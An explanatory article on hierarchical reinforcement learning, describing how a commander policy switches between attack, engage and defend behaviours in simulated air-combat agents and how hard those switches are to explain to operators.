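# Commander and control policies in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and how to check the switching between them

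## Background: policies, options and two-level control

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that divide a system's decisions between levels. In the two-level form, a high-level policy (the commander) picks a behaviour, and a low-level policy (the control policy for that behaviour) turns what the system senses into direct control actions until the behaviour ends. In a series of simulated air-combat studies from IDSIA, a Swiss artificial-intelligence institute, the behaviours are called attack, engage and defend. Terms vary across the field. Other authors call the commander a "high-level policy" or "policy selector", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists six names for the behaviours, including skills, subtasks and macro-actions.

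### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a warehouse robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the location of every obstacle. An action might be a pair of wheel speeds, and the reward might be 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise.

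Many agents receive only an observation, which is partial information about the state, such as the part of the warehouse that the robot's camera covers. A policy without memory can react only to what its current observation contains, which matters when someone later tries to explain its choices.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual measure is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

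$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts about 35% as much if it arrives ten steps later.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each available action. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy and the value function as the two things that reinforcement learning tries to learn. Some algorithms learn Q and then take the action with the highest value. Others adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic algorithms learn both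 a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) that makes training more stable.

A table can hold a policy for a small problem, but for large problems designers use a neural network. The network takes the observation as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and outputs an action or a set of probabilities. Training sets the weights, of which there are often many thousands, and no single weight has a meaning a person could identify. Krajna and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is harder to explain than supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Rewards arrive late, it is unclear which earlier action led to them, and each situation depends on the ones before it. The reason for an action may therefore be a reward many steps later.

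### What an option is

The standard account of temporally extended behaviour comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, and recent work such as *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on it. They define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
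- π is the option's own policy, the control policy in the terms used here.
- β is the stopping rule. For each state it gives the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, its stopping rule ends the option when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. The initiation set and stopping rule are useful because they limit the states the policy has to cover. For example, if a robot's docking option may start only where the battery charger is in sight, and stops as soon as the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, the designer needs a docking policy only for states where the charger is in sight. A single action also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts one step.

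A stopping rule that depends only on the current state cannot implement a time limit, because the state does not include how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

Many systems use less than the full triple. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often let every option start in any state and end after a fixed number of steps. Each option is then just a control policy with a fixed duration. An option named "defend" contains nothing that marks the situations in which defending is appropriate. Only the commander, usually a neural network, contains that information.

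### One cycle of a two-level system

Suppose the warehouse robot has three options: deliver, avoid and recharge. The commander receives an observation and picks one of the options that may start there, say deliver. The control policy for deliver then sets the wheel speeds at every step, while the commander does nothing, until the stopping rule ends the option. The system then calls the commander again with a new observation. Each such call is a decision point. It is also a switch if the commander picks a different option, such as avoid, but not if it picks deliver again.

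Sutton and colleagues point out that the combined system's actions, unlike an ordinary policy's, depend on which option is running as well as on the current state. For example, options for picking up an object and for putting one down may pass through the same intermediate state but require different actions there. Someone who records only states and actions would see the system act differently in the same state and could not tell why.

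The commander's decisions also differ from ordinary ones in length. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that every decision occupies one step and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The commander may choose an option that lasts three steps and then one that lasts forty. The model that fits is the semi-Markov decision process, in which the state and the chosen option together determine a joint probability for two things: the state in which the option will end and the number of steps it will take. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it stops, is a semi-Markov process for whatever does the choosing. The practical benefit is that known learning methods carry over. Their version of Q-learning updates the value of option o in state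 s once the option has ended after k steps:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here r is the discounted reward collected while the option ran, s′ is the state in which it ended, and α sets the size of the correction. If an option runs for three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, then r is 0.81 and the value of the next choice is weighted by 0.9³, or about 0.73. A slow option therefore has to lead to more reward than a fast one to be valued as highly. The commander's preference between options thus depends partly on how long it expects each to take, which can't be read from the options' names.

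The theorem requires a fixed set of options. If the control policies are still learning while the commander trains, the same choice in the same state leads to different results over time. This is one reason to finish training the control policies before training the commander.

It also assumes that each option runs to its end, which can be inefficient. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with seven landmarks, each with a controller that steers straight towards it. The best route that followed every controller to its landmark took 600 steps. They then had the system compare, at every step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and drop the option whenever choosing again looked better. This let it cut the corners of the route and finish in 474 steps. The best possible route without options took 425. Interrupting options this way never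 lowers the expected return as long as the values are correct. It also makes a switch possible at every step, and Klissarov and colleagues count the extra computation as a drawback.

### Three ways to build the upper level

The most important design here is the fixed menu. People decide in advance on a short list of behaviours, give each one a name and its own reward, and train a control policy for each. They then train a commander, whose output is its choice of one behaviour from the list.

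In goal-conditioned designs, the commander instead outputs a subgoal as numbers, such as the coordinates of a target position. A single control policy takes the subgoal as an additional input and tries to reach it. The possible subgoals have no names, and there may be infinitely many. A person can still interpret a subgoal that is a pair of map coordinates, but a point in a space the network has learned is much harder to interpret.

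In the last design, the agent learns the behaviours as well. An early version of the options paper, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, already allowed for options that designers supply, options that the agent learns, and mixtures of the two. Option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues published in 2017, learns the control policies, their stopping rules and the commander together from the reward for the whole task. The designer chooses the number of options but learns what they do only after training, and they may not do distinct things. Any name for such an option is an interpretation made afterwards. In a fixed menu, the designer names each policy before training, so the name records the intended behaviour, though training can still produce a policy that does something else.

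In systems with several agents, the agents share a policy when each runs a copy of the same network on its own observations, so one agent's experience improves the policy for all of them. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use full information, such as the global state and every agent's action, but in operation each agent acts only on its local observation (Pierron and Lahire, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*). In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

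### Why designers use two levels

The main reason for two-level control is the long horizon of many tasks. An agent that must take hundreds of small actions before any reward arrives has little to learn from, whereas a commander may make only a handful of choices in that time. Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Planning with single moves extended useful values outward from the goal by only one cell per round, so most of the grid still had none after two rounds. With options that led from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways, two rounds produced a complete and optimal plan. That test favoured the options because the goal was in a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single moves.

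Klissarov and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a fixed set of options usually makes learning faster but may rule out the best behaviour. For example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors is quick with ordinary doors but can struggle with one that sticks.

Designers also want to reuse and replace parts. A working control policy can be used with several commanders, and designers can test and repair it separately. Reuse also saves training time. In one dogfighting agent that Pierron and Lahire survey, the control policies took nearly a month to train and the policy selectors up to a week, so there is good reason to leave the control policies unchanged when revising the selectors.

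### The claim that hierarchy aids understanding

Another benefit often claimed for a menu of named behaviours, and the one at issue here, is that it makes a system easier to understand. Authors tend to conflate two parts of this claim. The first is that an observer can tell from the name what the system is currently doing. The second is that the observer can tell why the commander chose that behaviour over the others. The first could be true even if the second is false.

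Klissarov and colleagues write that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour, but that those that do can help. Their example is a robot in a building. Most people can't interpret the forces at its joints, but they can easily follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". This argument is about what hierarchy could offer, and they also warn that abstraction can hide important details.

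*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and classes hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", meaning that a policy's form alone lets a reader explain each decision. They are the largest group in that category, with 20 of its 54 works, ahead of sets of rules and decision trees. Saulières notes, however, that researchers developed hierarchy to improve performance and generalisation, not explainability, and that only 12 of the 20 works aim at interpretability. In several of those 12, something other than the hierarchy makes the policy readable. Four attach symbolic labels or plain-language descriptions to one of the levels, and in three a planner builds the high-level policy from symbolic actions. A neural network that chooses among other neural networks does not meet the survey's definition, because a reader can see which one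 it chose but the rule behind the choice is as opaque as any other network.

Pierron and Lahire write that hierarchical structure and staged training can yield "competitive and interpretable behaviour" in an air-combat agent. The result they cite, a 5–0 win over a human instructor pilot, supports the claim that the behaviour is competitive but not the claim that it is interpretable.

The most useful of the four assessments is the oldest, *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022). It holds that hierarchy improves "architectural explainability" because an observer can see how the upper level schedules the lower one, and that even people with no background in the field can follow this. But it adds that the observer sees only the general intention of the high-level policy, and can't quantitatively analyse what influenced the agent at a particular step.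 In the survey's comparison of methods, hierarchical explanations rate high for clarity and low for fineness of detail. The evidence is also thin, because all the hierarchical work surveyed supports its claim to be explainable by describing examples, a standard that Qing and colleagues class as informal and subjective. They prefer tests with people, which measure how well someone who has seen the explanation can predict what the agent does, and how far that person trusts it.

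## How a commander chooses between attack, engage and defend

To explain a commander's choice, we need to know what information it received, which options it had and what its training rewarded. The IDSIA studies describe all three in detail. The most realistic of them, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), simulates dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft) in three dimensions, with three to ten aircraft a side. It uses JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, for the flight physics. Each team mixes supersonic F-16s with slower A-4s, all armed only with a cannon. An aircraft that flies into an enemy's firing zone, which reaches 3.5 km and spans 8°, has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step.

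The F-16 and the A-4 each have their own commander and their own attack, engage and defend policies, which makes eight networks in all. Aircraft of the same type run copies of the same four networks.

### What each control policy learns to do

The three control policies have the same controls: aileron, elevator, rudder, throttle and a command to fire. They also receive the same kind of observation, which covers their own aircraft and the nearest enemy. Only their rewards differ, though every policy loses 5 for crashing, leaving the map or getting shot down, and 0.1 for each shot it fires.

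Engage earns its reward for position. The ideal is to be directly behind the enemy and pointing at it, with wings level and within 3.5 km. Selmonaj and colleagues score four conditions between 0 and 1 and combine them:

$$r_p = \sqrt{b_a \cdot b_t \cdot b_r \cdot b_d}$$

Here b_a depends on the aspect angle, which is how far the aircraft is from the line directly behind the enemy's tail. b_t depends on the antenna train angle, which is how far the enemy is from the direction of the aircraft's nose. The other two scores depend on roll and distance. The formula multiplies the scores, so one low score removes most of the reward. An error of 10° in either angle reduces its score to 0.37, and an error of 20° in the antenna train angle reduces b_t almost to zero. Each step adds 0.05 times r_p to the reward, so a hundred steps in the ideal position offset the penalty for one crash. The engage policy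 receives no reward for a kill and a penalty for each shot, so the reward does little to encourage firing.

The attack policy receives a reward of 1 to 10 for a kill, and the designers intended the reward to be higher the more directly the aircraft attacks from behind. The policy also receives up to 0.05 per step for a looser version of the engage position that omits b_t. This per-step reward encourages the aircraft to approach.

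The defend policy's reward at each step is the increase in its distance from the enemy, divided by the size of the map. Ignoring discounting, the changes in distance over a flight add up to the final distance minus the initial distance, so the policy gains nothing by moving closer and then away again. It observes only the nearest enemy, so it could flee from one opponent straight towards another.

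The attack and engage policies overlap because attack also learns to approach, so a commander could never choose engage and still get kills. The commander has to learn when an aircraft should switch from manoeuvring for a better position to attacking, because the rewards don't determine this.

### The commander's inputs, options and reward

The commander chooses separately for each aircraft, based on an observation of that aircraft, the two closest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. In the formal model, its network assigns probabilities to attack, engage and defend, and the system samples one, so the same observation can lead to different choices.

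The chosen control policy then works from a narrower observation, which includes only the nearest opponent. A second opponent can therefore affect which behaviour the commander picks, but not how the control policy flies the aircraft unless that opponent becomes the nearest. For example, the commander might pick defend because a second opponent has appeared, but the aircraft would then flee from the first.

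The commander's reward has two terms:

$$r_{\text{commander}} = r_e + r_k$$

The first, r_e, is a penalty of 5 when the aircraft crashes, leaves the map or is lost to enemy fire. The second, r_k, is a reward of 1 to 5 for a kill, which again depends on position. The system sums both over the time the option runs. A kill that earns the full 5 therefore only offsets the loss of the aircraft, whereas under the attack policy's own reward a perfect kill is worth twice the penalty for a loss. No term rewards a particular distance, angle or choice of behaviour. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the reward simple so that the commander could learn its own strategy.

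The reward is also individual, so an aircraft gains nothing directly when a teammate gets a kill. An observer who sees an aircraft switch to defend near a teammate in trouble shouldn't assume that the commander has learned to protect teammates, because the reward has no term for protecting them.

An option ends when an aircraft is lost or after at most 15 low-level executions, and the paper describes no limits on where an option may start. The simulator advances 0.01 seconds per step. If one execution takes one step, the limit is 0.15 seconds, and each aircraft reaches six or seven decision points per second. Even that may be too slow to correct a mistake. An aircraft in an enemy's firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each step, which adds up to 99% over three steps. Twelve more steps may then pass before the commander can choose again.

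### Control policies first, then the commander

Selmonaj and colleagues trained the control policies in one-against-one fights at four levels of difficulty. At the first level the opponent flew between random locations. At the second it flew towards the learning aircraft and fired. The third level was self-play, and at the fourth the opponent used a randomly chosen policy from the third in each fight. Training at the fourth level clearly improved the attack policy. In direct fights against the third-level version, the fourth-level version won 64% and lost 15% with the F-16, and won 56% and lost 19% with the A-4.

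They then froze the control policies and trained the commander in three-against-three battles. The opponents had no commander and used the same kinds of control policy in fixed proportions of 40% attack, 40% engage and 20% defend. The commander was trained using centralised training with decentralised execution, so an explanation of its choice must rest on its local observation, even if someone replaying the battle can see much more. On a 32-core computer, training took about 10 hours for the first level of each control policy and up to 30 hours for each later level and each commander.

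The commander learns from what the frozen policies do, regardless of their names. If a policy called "attack" tended to break off combat in some situation, the commander could learn to select it there to disengage. This is plausible because the IDSIA group saw aircraft flee under the fight policy in an earlier version.

### The two-dimensional versions

The group had built two simpler systems before, in which aircraft flew at constant altitude. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, and *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, May 2025) describes the second. Both systems had an agile type of aircraft with rockets and a slower type with a longer cannon range, and a single commander served both types.

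There were only two control policies, fight and escape, but the commander also chose whom to fight. In 2023 it could pick any of the three closest opponents, and in May 2025 either of the two closest. Changing from one opponent to another therefore counts as a switch, even though the behaviour is "fight" both times. In the best configuration of May 2025, where the commander chose between two opponents, it won 63.7% of battles. It won 53.5% when "fight" always meant the nearest opponent, and only 48.2% when it could observe and choose among three. In the three-dimensional version, the commander cannot choose a target.

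These commanders' networks also had a memory, a gated recurrent unit that carries a summary of earlier observations from one call to the next. In May 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues compared a network with this unit to two networks without it. All three reached similar rewards in training, but the one with memory won more often in evaluation. Memory makes the commander harder to inspect, because two identical observations can lead to different choices if different events came before them. Reproducing a choice therefore requires the contents of the memory as well as the observation. The network they describe for the three-dimensional version has no recurrent unit.

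The timing of the decision points also differed. The two-dimensional system called the commander after ten steps, or about one second at the usual step length, and earlier if certain events occurred. In 2023 these events were:

- the loss of any aircraft;
- an aircraft coming within 6 km of the edge of the map;
- an aircraft on either side reaching a favourable firing position;
- two opponents facing an aircraft from less than 5 km away.

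The May 2025 version dropped the last of these and shortened the edge distance to 5 km. Decision points therefore cluster around close encounters rather than being spread evenly through a battle.

The reward for fleeing also changed. In 2023 the escape policy earned a small amount for every step it spent more than 13 km from an opponent and lost the same amount for every step within 6 km. In May 2025 Selmonaj and colleagues tested larger rewards of this kind and found that the policy survived longer with penalties alone. With the distance rewards, an aircraft could earn so much by staying far away that its total stayed positive even after an opponent shot it down. The defend policy in three dimensions avoids this problem because it earns a distance reward only for increasing its distance.

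### The designers' rule for a correct switch

In both two-dimensional versions, the commander earned 1 for a kill and lost 1 when its aircraft was shot down, with a further penalty for leaving the map. It also received a small extra reward for making particular choices in particular situations. The designers defined this extra reward using distances and angles, so an inspector can use it to check which choices they considered correct.

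| Version | Choice | Conditions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fight any of the observed opponents | An opponent is within 5 km and within 30° of the aircraft's nose, and the aircraft is within 50° of the line behind that opponent's tail | +0.1 |
| May 2025 | Fight a particular opponent | That opponent is within 5 km and within 15° of the aircraft's nose | +0.1 |
| May 2025 | Escape | An opponent is within 5 km and has the aircraft within 15° of its nose, while the opponent is more than 30° from the aircraft's nose | +0.1 |
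| May 2025 | Fight an opponent that is no longer active | None | −0.1 |

The 2023 rule covered only decisions to fight. The May 2025 rule added escape and required more accurate aim, but it no longer required the aircraft to be behind its opponent. Two aircraft flying straight at each other therefore both meet the condition for fighting, and neither meets the condition for escape. Selmonaj and colleagues report that the fight policy's remaining losses came mostly from such head-on encounters, in which both aircraft fire and each is equally likely to destroy the other, so fighting is risky in a situation where the rule favors it.

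The rule also doesn't settle some difficult cases. Suppose one opponent is 3 km ahead, 10° from the aircraft's nose, and another is 4 km behind and pointing straight at the aircraft. The first meets the condition for fighting and the second meets the one for escape, so either choice earns 0.1. Beyond 5 km, the rule does not distinguish between fighting an active opponent and escaping. The 5 km threshold also doesn't match the cannon's range, which was 2 km for one aircraft type and 4.5 km for the other.

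In the best configuration, the commander won 63.7% of 1,000 battles with the extra reward and 55.9% without it, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Results were mixed for a central commander, one network that chose for all aircraft at once, although the authors write that the extra reward had the opposite effect there. When the central commander observed two opponents per aircraft, its win rate with the extra reward was 1.5 points lower in one comparison and 0.9 points lower in another, which is within chance variation. When it observed three, its win rate was 4.4 and 6.1 points higher with the reward.

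The commander can still learn to ignore a reward of 0.1 where another choice leads to more kills, so the rule is a standard to compare its choices with, and can't replace a record of them. The three-dimensional commander had no such reward, so nobody has written down what a correct switch between attack, engage and defend would be. An inspector could start from the older rule but would have to add conditions for engage and change the numbers, because the cannon's range and angle are different.

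### Lockheed Martin's policy selector

The IDSIA group cites an earlier system with a similar structure, Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the trials to test whether AI could fly an F-16 in simulated one-against-one dogfights, and eight teams took part. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry and calls the commander a "policy selector".

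The selector chose among three control policies. The control zone policy tried to reach a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not dislodge it. The aggressive shooter preferred close shots, which do the most damage but leave the aircraft open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter valued shots equally at all distances and tried to hold a position from which it could keep scoring. The names of the two shooters refer only to how they attack. In defence, the conservative shooter evaded more aggressively, because its penalty for coming under fire was the same at every distance, while the aggressive shooter's penalty was smaller at long range.

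Each of the three policies could fight an entire engagement alone, but none was best in every situation. The aggressive shooter did better when the aircraft started head to head, and the control zone policy did better from neutral positions. This gave Pope and colleagues a reason to switch between them.

They trained the control policies separately, froze them and then trained the selector. The control policies acted 50 times per simulated second. The selector chose a policy 10 times per second, and no events triggered extra choices. It received a subset of the control policies' inputs, which left out accelerations and the positions of the control surfaces. The simulator supplied the opponent's position, speed and attitude without sensor noise, an advantage a real aircraft would not have.

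The selector's reward had four terms. The selector earned reward for holding the opponent in its gun zone and lost a similar amount when the opponent did the same to it. It also lost a little in proportion to the angle between its nose and the opponent, and it lost reward for flying too low. Every control policy had already learned to avoid low altitude, but Pope and colleagues added the last penalty because some combinations of switches could still bring the aircraft too low. A sequence of choices can therefore be dangerous even when each control policy is safe on its own, and checking only the individual policies would miss this.

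The two smaller penalties may have helped the selector learn. The team tested each version of the selector in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. A version whose reward had only the two gun terms won 91 more fights than it lost. Two versions with all four terms and the same control policies won 119 and 126 more than they lost, although their training also used different starting positions. In three dimensions, the IDSIA commander's reward is sparser, with terms only for kills and losses.

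Pope and colleagues also found that the same network with the same inputs gave slightly different outputs on different models of graphics processor. The differences were around one millionth, but at 50 actions per second they built up and sometimes changed who won. To address this, the team trained with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. Anyone replaying a fight to study a switch needs to control for these differences too.

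Lockheed Martin's agent was second after the first two days of the tournament, won its semi-final and lost the final to the agent from Heron Systems. All four teams in the championship round could also play a separate best-of-five match against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Pope and colleagues, from the Lockheed Martin team, report that their agent won its match 5–0 in simulation. Later accounts tend to confuse this match with the tournament, but beating the pilot does not show that an agent was the champion.

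### What the win rates show

In the three-dimensional study, a team wins by destroying every opponent and loses when it has no aircraft left. Any other outcome is a draw. For the evaluation, Selmonaj and colleagues made the opponents more aggressive, with 70% attack, 20% engage and 10% defend. They also allowed battles to last up to ten times as long as in training, because otherwise the larger ones mostly ended in draws. They compared a system with no hierarchy and commanders trained with two algorithms, MA-PPO and MA-SPO. MA-PPO is a multi-agent version of the standard proximal policy optimisation method. MA-SPO is their own adaptation of a newer method that limits each change to the policy in a different way. Each figure comes from 1,000 battles.

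| Aircraft a side | Commander with MA-SPO: win / loss | Commander with MA-PPO: win / loss | No hierarchy: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% / 7% | 88% / 9% | 0% / 98% |
| 5 | 87% / 9% | 82% / 12% | 0% / 95% |
| 10 | 83% / 11% | 80% / 13% | 0% / 94% |

Hierarchy may not explain all of the 0% in the last column, because the systems differed in several other ways. The system without hierarchy had no staged training, did not practice against a range of earlier policies, and had to learn from the start against opponents that already flew well. It also used a different network and received different information. The authors acknowledge that they did not test the training stages separately and relied on this comparison instead. In May 2025 they had found that a fight policy did worse without staged training than the same network did with it, so some of the gap probably comes from training.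 A fairer test would train a single network against the same sequence of opponents for the same total time.

The difference between the two algorithms is less certain than it appears in the table. The gap between 83% and 80% at ten a side is about 1.7 standard errors, and the gap at three a side is about 1.4, so either could easily be chance. Only the five-point gap at five a side is clear, at about three standard errors. These calculations cover chance variation between battles but not how much the commanders would differ if the authors repeated the training.

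The commander's record against its opponents is a better guide to its value. The opponents had equal numbers and the same kinds of control policy, but they used those policies in fixed proportions instead of having a commander choose. If choosing by situation brought no benefit, wins and losses should be roughly equal. Selmonaj and colleagues used this reasoning in 2023, when their commander did well in small teams but won and lost about equally in large ones. They attributed the large-team result partly to the commander's limited view. In three dimensions, the ratio of wins to losses was 90 to 7 at three a side and 83 to 11 at ten a side, so the commander's choices almost certainly helped.

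This does not show whether the commander is better than a simple fixed strategy, such as always attacking. Opponents that spend part of their time in engage or defend may be easy to beat. In the May 2025 version, the commander won nearly half of its battles against opponents that always fought, but it lost to them more often than to opponents that sometimes fled. The three-dimensional study does not include this test.

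Pope and colleagues compared their selector with the control policies it used. They report that the selector won at least as often as the best single control policy against every opponent, and significantly more often against many of them. The final version won 65 and lost 16 of 100 fights against its own aggressive shooter, and won 62 and lost 26 of 100 against its own conservative shooter. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that switching itself improves performance, because both sides used the same control policies. The margins are probably slightly too high, since the team chose this version from 13 partly for its results against these same opponents.

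### Other hierarchical designs

Pierron and Lahire's survey compares 22 air-combat systems and shows that a commander choosing from a few behaviours is only one of several designs. The most similar system, by Kong and colleagues (2023), is for team combat. Its upper level chooses among three control policies, for offence, defence and aggressive shooting, but it learns to choose for the benefit of the team, and nearby aircraft can exchange information. An aircraft may therefore switch policies because of something a teammate observed, which would not appear in a record of its own sensors.

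In the Light Aircraft Game, an open simulation environment, the upper level issues commands such as a change of heading or the launch of a missile, and a trained controller carries them out. These commands specify exactly what the aircraft should do next, but they make its purpose less clear than "defend" does, because an aircraft may turn left to attack or to flee.

In a design by Piao and colleagues (2024), the upper level also learns how long to wait between decisions, whereas Lockheed Martin's selector decides at a fixed interval and the IDSIA commanders have a time limit. An inspector would then have to explain the timing of a decision as well as its content.

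In a system by Kuroswiski and colleagues (2025), written rules propose manoeuvres and a trained neural network evaluates them. A person can consult the rules to find out why a manoeuvre was available, but why the network rates one above another still needs an explanation.

Pierron and Lahire's survey is useful for comparing designs but unreliable on some details that matter for inspection. It says that Lockheed Martin's selector chose a policy at every time step, but Pope and colleagues say it chose one every fifth step. The survey also lists the 2023 IDSIA system as using independent learners for combat beyond visual range, but in their own paper Selmonaj and colleagues describe combat within visual range and a critic that received information about all the aircraft.

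The survey also lists public code for the 2023 IDSIA system and the Light Aircraft Game, but none for the systems by Lockheed Martin and by Kong and colleagues. The IDSIA group has published code for its three-dimensional version too, so outsiders can run its commanders and record their choices.

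## Deciding what to check: what an operator cannot see

Suppose an operator watches a three-against-three battle on a screen that labels each friendly aircraft with its current behaviour. One label changes from "engage" to "attack". The operator now knows which control policy is running, but not why the commander picked it, how close the commander came to picking "defend", or how long the choice will last. The label also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will do what most people mean by "attack".

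In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) from the IDSIA group write that a lack of explainability limits the use of such systems in sensitive military settings.

### Where the reasons are hidden

The commander is a neural network, as hard to interpret as the networks it chooses between. In the three-dimensional study, all of these networks have layers of 200 units, with 40,000 weights connecting two such layers. The label shows neither this computation nor the probability the commander gave its choice, so "attack" looks the same at 95% as at 40%. A display could easily include all three probabilities, but they would not explain the choice either.

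Operators will tend to explain a switch by what they see on the screen, which may not be what the commander received. In the May 2025 version, the commander observes the position, speed and heading of its own aircraft, and the positions and angles of the two closest opponents and two closest friendly aircraft. It does not observe ammunition, although the fight policy does. So an aircraft that breaks off just after firing its last shot can't have fled because it ran out of ammunition, though an operator who can see the ammunition count will probably conclude that it did. The commander also has no input for the type of aircraft or for the third-closest opponent, even if that opponent is prominent on the operator's map.

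In the two-dimensional versions, the commander's memory also holds past observations that a map of current positions doesn't show. An operator who has watched the whole battle has seen the same events but can't tell which of them still affect the commander's choice.

The timing of a switch can also be misleading. In both versions, the commander chooses again for every aircraft as soon as one option ends. In the May 2025 version, the loss of any aircraft on either side ends every running option. An aircraft may therefore switch from fight to escape just as another is shot down 40 km away. The loss explains why the commander chose at that moment, but the choice depends on the first aircraft's own observation, which may not include the lost aircraft.

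An operator may also have too many choices to follow. If the three-dimensional commander does choose six or seven times per second for each aircraft, it makes more than 60 choices per second for a team of ten. Many will repeat the previous choice, but an operator still couldn't review them one by one.

### Explaining a team that has no joint plan

SUPSI, the university of applied sciences that co-runs IDSIA, says the group's research on explanation deals with an intelligent system that manages an entire fleet, which makes interpretation harder. But in the shared design that the group prefers, the commander chooses for each aircraft separately, and no part of the system has to represent what the whole team is trying to do.

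In the three-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues approximate the team's strategy by averaging the options chosen for both types of aircraft. This average can be the same for very different kinds of teamwork. If each behaviour accounts for a third of the choices in a battle, one aircraft may have attacked throughout while another manoeuvred and the third stayed away, which would look like a division of roles. Or all three may have gone through the same sequence of behaviours without regard for each other.

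The aircraft can still learn to work together, because the commander observes a friendly aircraft and can learn choices that fit what teammates usually do. But a statement such as "the team decided to hold back" would describe the result of several choices, and an inspector would have to explain each choice from the inputs behind it.

The central commander from May 2025 makes one joint choice for the whole team. Its best version won 60.6% of battles, and the gap between that and the best shared commander's result could be due to chance. However, it works only for a fixed team size. Designers who need to explain team decisions might accept that limit, but they would still have to explain why the neural network made each joint choice.

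### What the designers claim and what they admit

In the introduction to the May 2025 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues list explainability among their contributions. They write that deep-learning systems are often black boxes and that their approach addresses this by "enabling explainability through the analysis of its hierarchical components".

The same paper later compares four commanders by how often each chose to fight the nearest, second-nearest or third-nearest opponent. One central commander mainly chose the nearest. Another chose the most distant opponent more often than the rest did, and a shared commander often chose the second-nearest. The authors acknowledge that this variation is hard to explain. A commander's behavior depends on the particular battle and on what the control policies do between one call and the next.

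The second of these causes complicates any attempt to study the levels separately. The commander picks an opponent, the fight policy flies the aircraft for up to ten steps, and the commander then chooses again based on a situation that the fight policy helped create. The opponents are numbered by distance, so their numbering can also change during those steps. If the aircraft flies past its target and another opponent is now closer, a commander that keeps the same target must switch its choice from "nearest" to "second-nearest". In a count of choices, this would look like a change of preference.

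A commander's habits are hard to predict from its design, as the group's results for the extra reward show. This reward was given for choices the designers considered correct. Among commanders that could choose between three opponents, adding it lowered the share of fight choices from 91.2% to 84.9% in the shared version but raised it from 84.8% to 93.7% in the central one. The group suggests that the central commander's view of the full state may be the cause, but did not test this. Ordinary variation between training runs could also produce such shifts.

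The claim in the introduction is therefore only partly justified. Because the system has separate components, the researchers could count choices, remove one part at a time and measure the effect on winning. A single network that mapped observations straight to rudder movements would have no such choices to count. But these analyses describe the commander's usual choices and performance over many battles, and don't explain why it made a particular switch. In the three-dimensional study, the group left for later work the question of which distances and angles lead to each option.

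### Mode awareness in the cockpit

Airline pilots have faced a similar problem for decades. An autopilot has modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and the same control input can have different effects in different modes. Earl Wiener, who studied crews of highly automated airliners for NASA in the 1980s, reported that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

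Human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods call the ability to answer such questions mode awareness. In an experiment they published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight designed to test their knowledge of the flight management system. Most of the difficulties came from poor mode awareness and gaps in the pilots' understanding of the system. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) highlights modes that change without a direct instruction from the pilot, for example because the aircraft has reached a target altitude. Older automation mostly changed mode when someone pressed a button, so pilots could keep track by remembering what they had done, but with newer systems they had to monitor the automation itself.

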